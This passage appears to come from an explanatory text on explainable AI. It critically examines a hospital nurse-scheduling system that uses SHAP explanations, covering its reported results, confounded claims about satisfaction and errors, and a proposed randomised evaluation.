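The system first uses a model to predict how much work each nurse can take on, based on features such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime. An optimisation program then assigns shifts, balancing fairness, the nurses' preferences and the hospital's staffing needs. Each nurse could see SHAP explanations based on her own data and had an hour's training in using the system and interpreting the explanations.

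| Measure | Manual scheduling | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on scheduling each month | 32 | 6 |
| Error rate | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Shift preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Night shifts given to novices (27% of the nurses) | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| Nurses' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Eighty-two nurses (52.6%) looked at the explanations at least once in each scheduling cycle. Those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied (r = 0.456), which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction. But Shia and colleagues acknowledge that nurses who were already happy with the system may have been more willing to explore it. Nurses who are comfortable with software might also open the explanations more often and find the whole system easier to use.

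The overall rise in satisfaction is also hard to attribute to SHAP, because the explanations arrived at the same time as fairer shifts, fewer errors and schedules that met more of the nurses' preferences. Any of these could have contributed to the rise. Shia and colleagues argue that nurses would have been unlikely to keep using the system without explanations, but no department used it without them. They also credit SHAP with much of the fall in errors, although the optimisation program itself enforces rules such as minimum rest between shifts.

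In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts. At least 40 of these nurses did not look at the explanations regularly. They may have needed the explanations only occasionally, or they may have given a favourable answer about a system they liked. Shia and colleagues did not test whether anyone interpreted the SHAP values correctly, which they name as a limitation.

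The SHAP explanations also did not fully cover what the nurses wanted to know. They explained the predictions of workload capacity, but the optimisation program decides who works on which night. A nurse's shift depends partly on her colleagues' fatigue, skills and requests, which she could not see for privacy reasons. The explanation could show why the model predicted that she could take on more work, but not why she had to work on Saturday instead of someone else. Bob's bank would have the same problem if it explained his score but not its cut-off.

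The explanations did help settle disputes. One manager said there were fewer complaints about unfair schedules, and she could show the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned a shift. Fewer complaints might mean that nurses understood the reasons, that the shifts had become fairer, or that nurses found it hard to argue with a chart. In the last case, a nurse with a valid objection would be worse off. A hundred nurses also said the explanations helped them find ways to improve their scheduling priority, but Shia and colleagues do not report whether those strategies worked.

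The hospital could have separated these effects by giving every department the new schedules but showing explanations in only four, chosen at random, for the first few months. It could then have tested which form of explanation helps people make better decisions by asking nurses to check schedules that contained known mistakes, with one group seeing feature contributions and another seeing counterfactuals. For each group, it could have counted how many mistakes the nurses caught and how many correct shifts they challenged.
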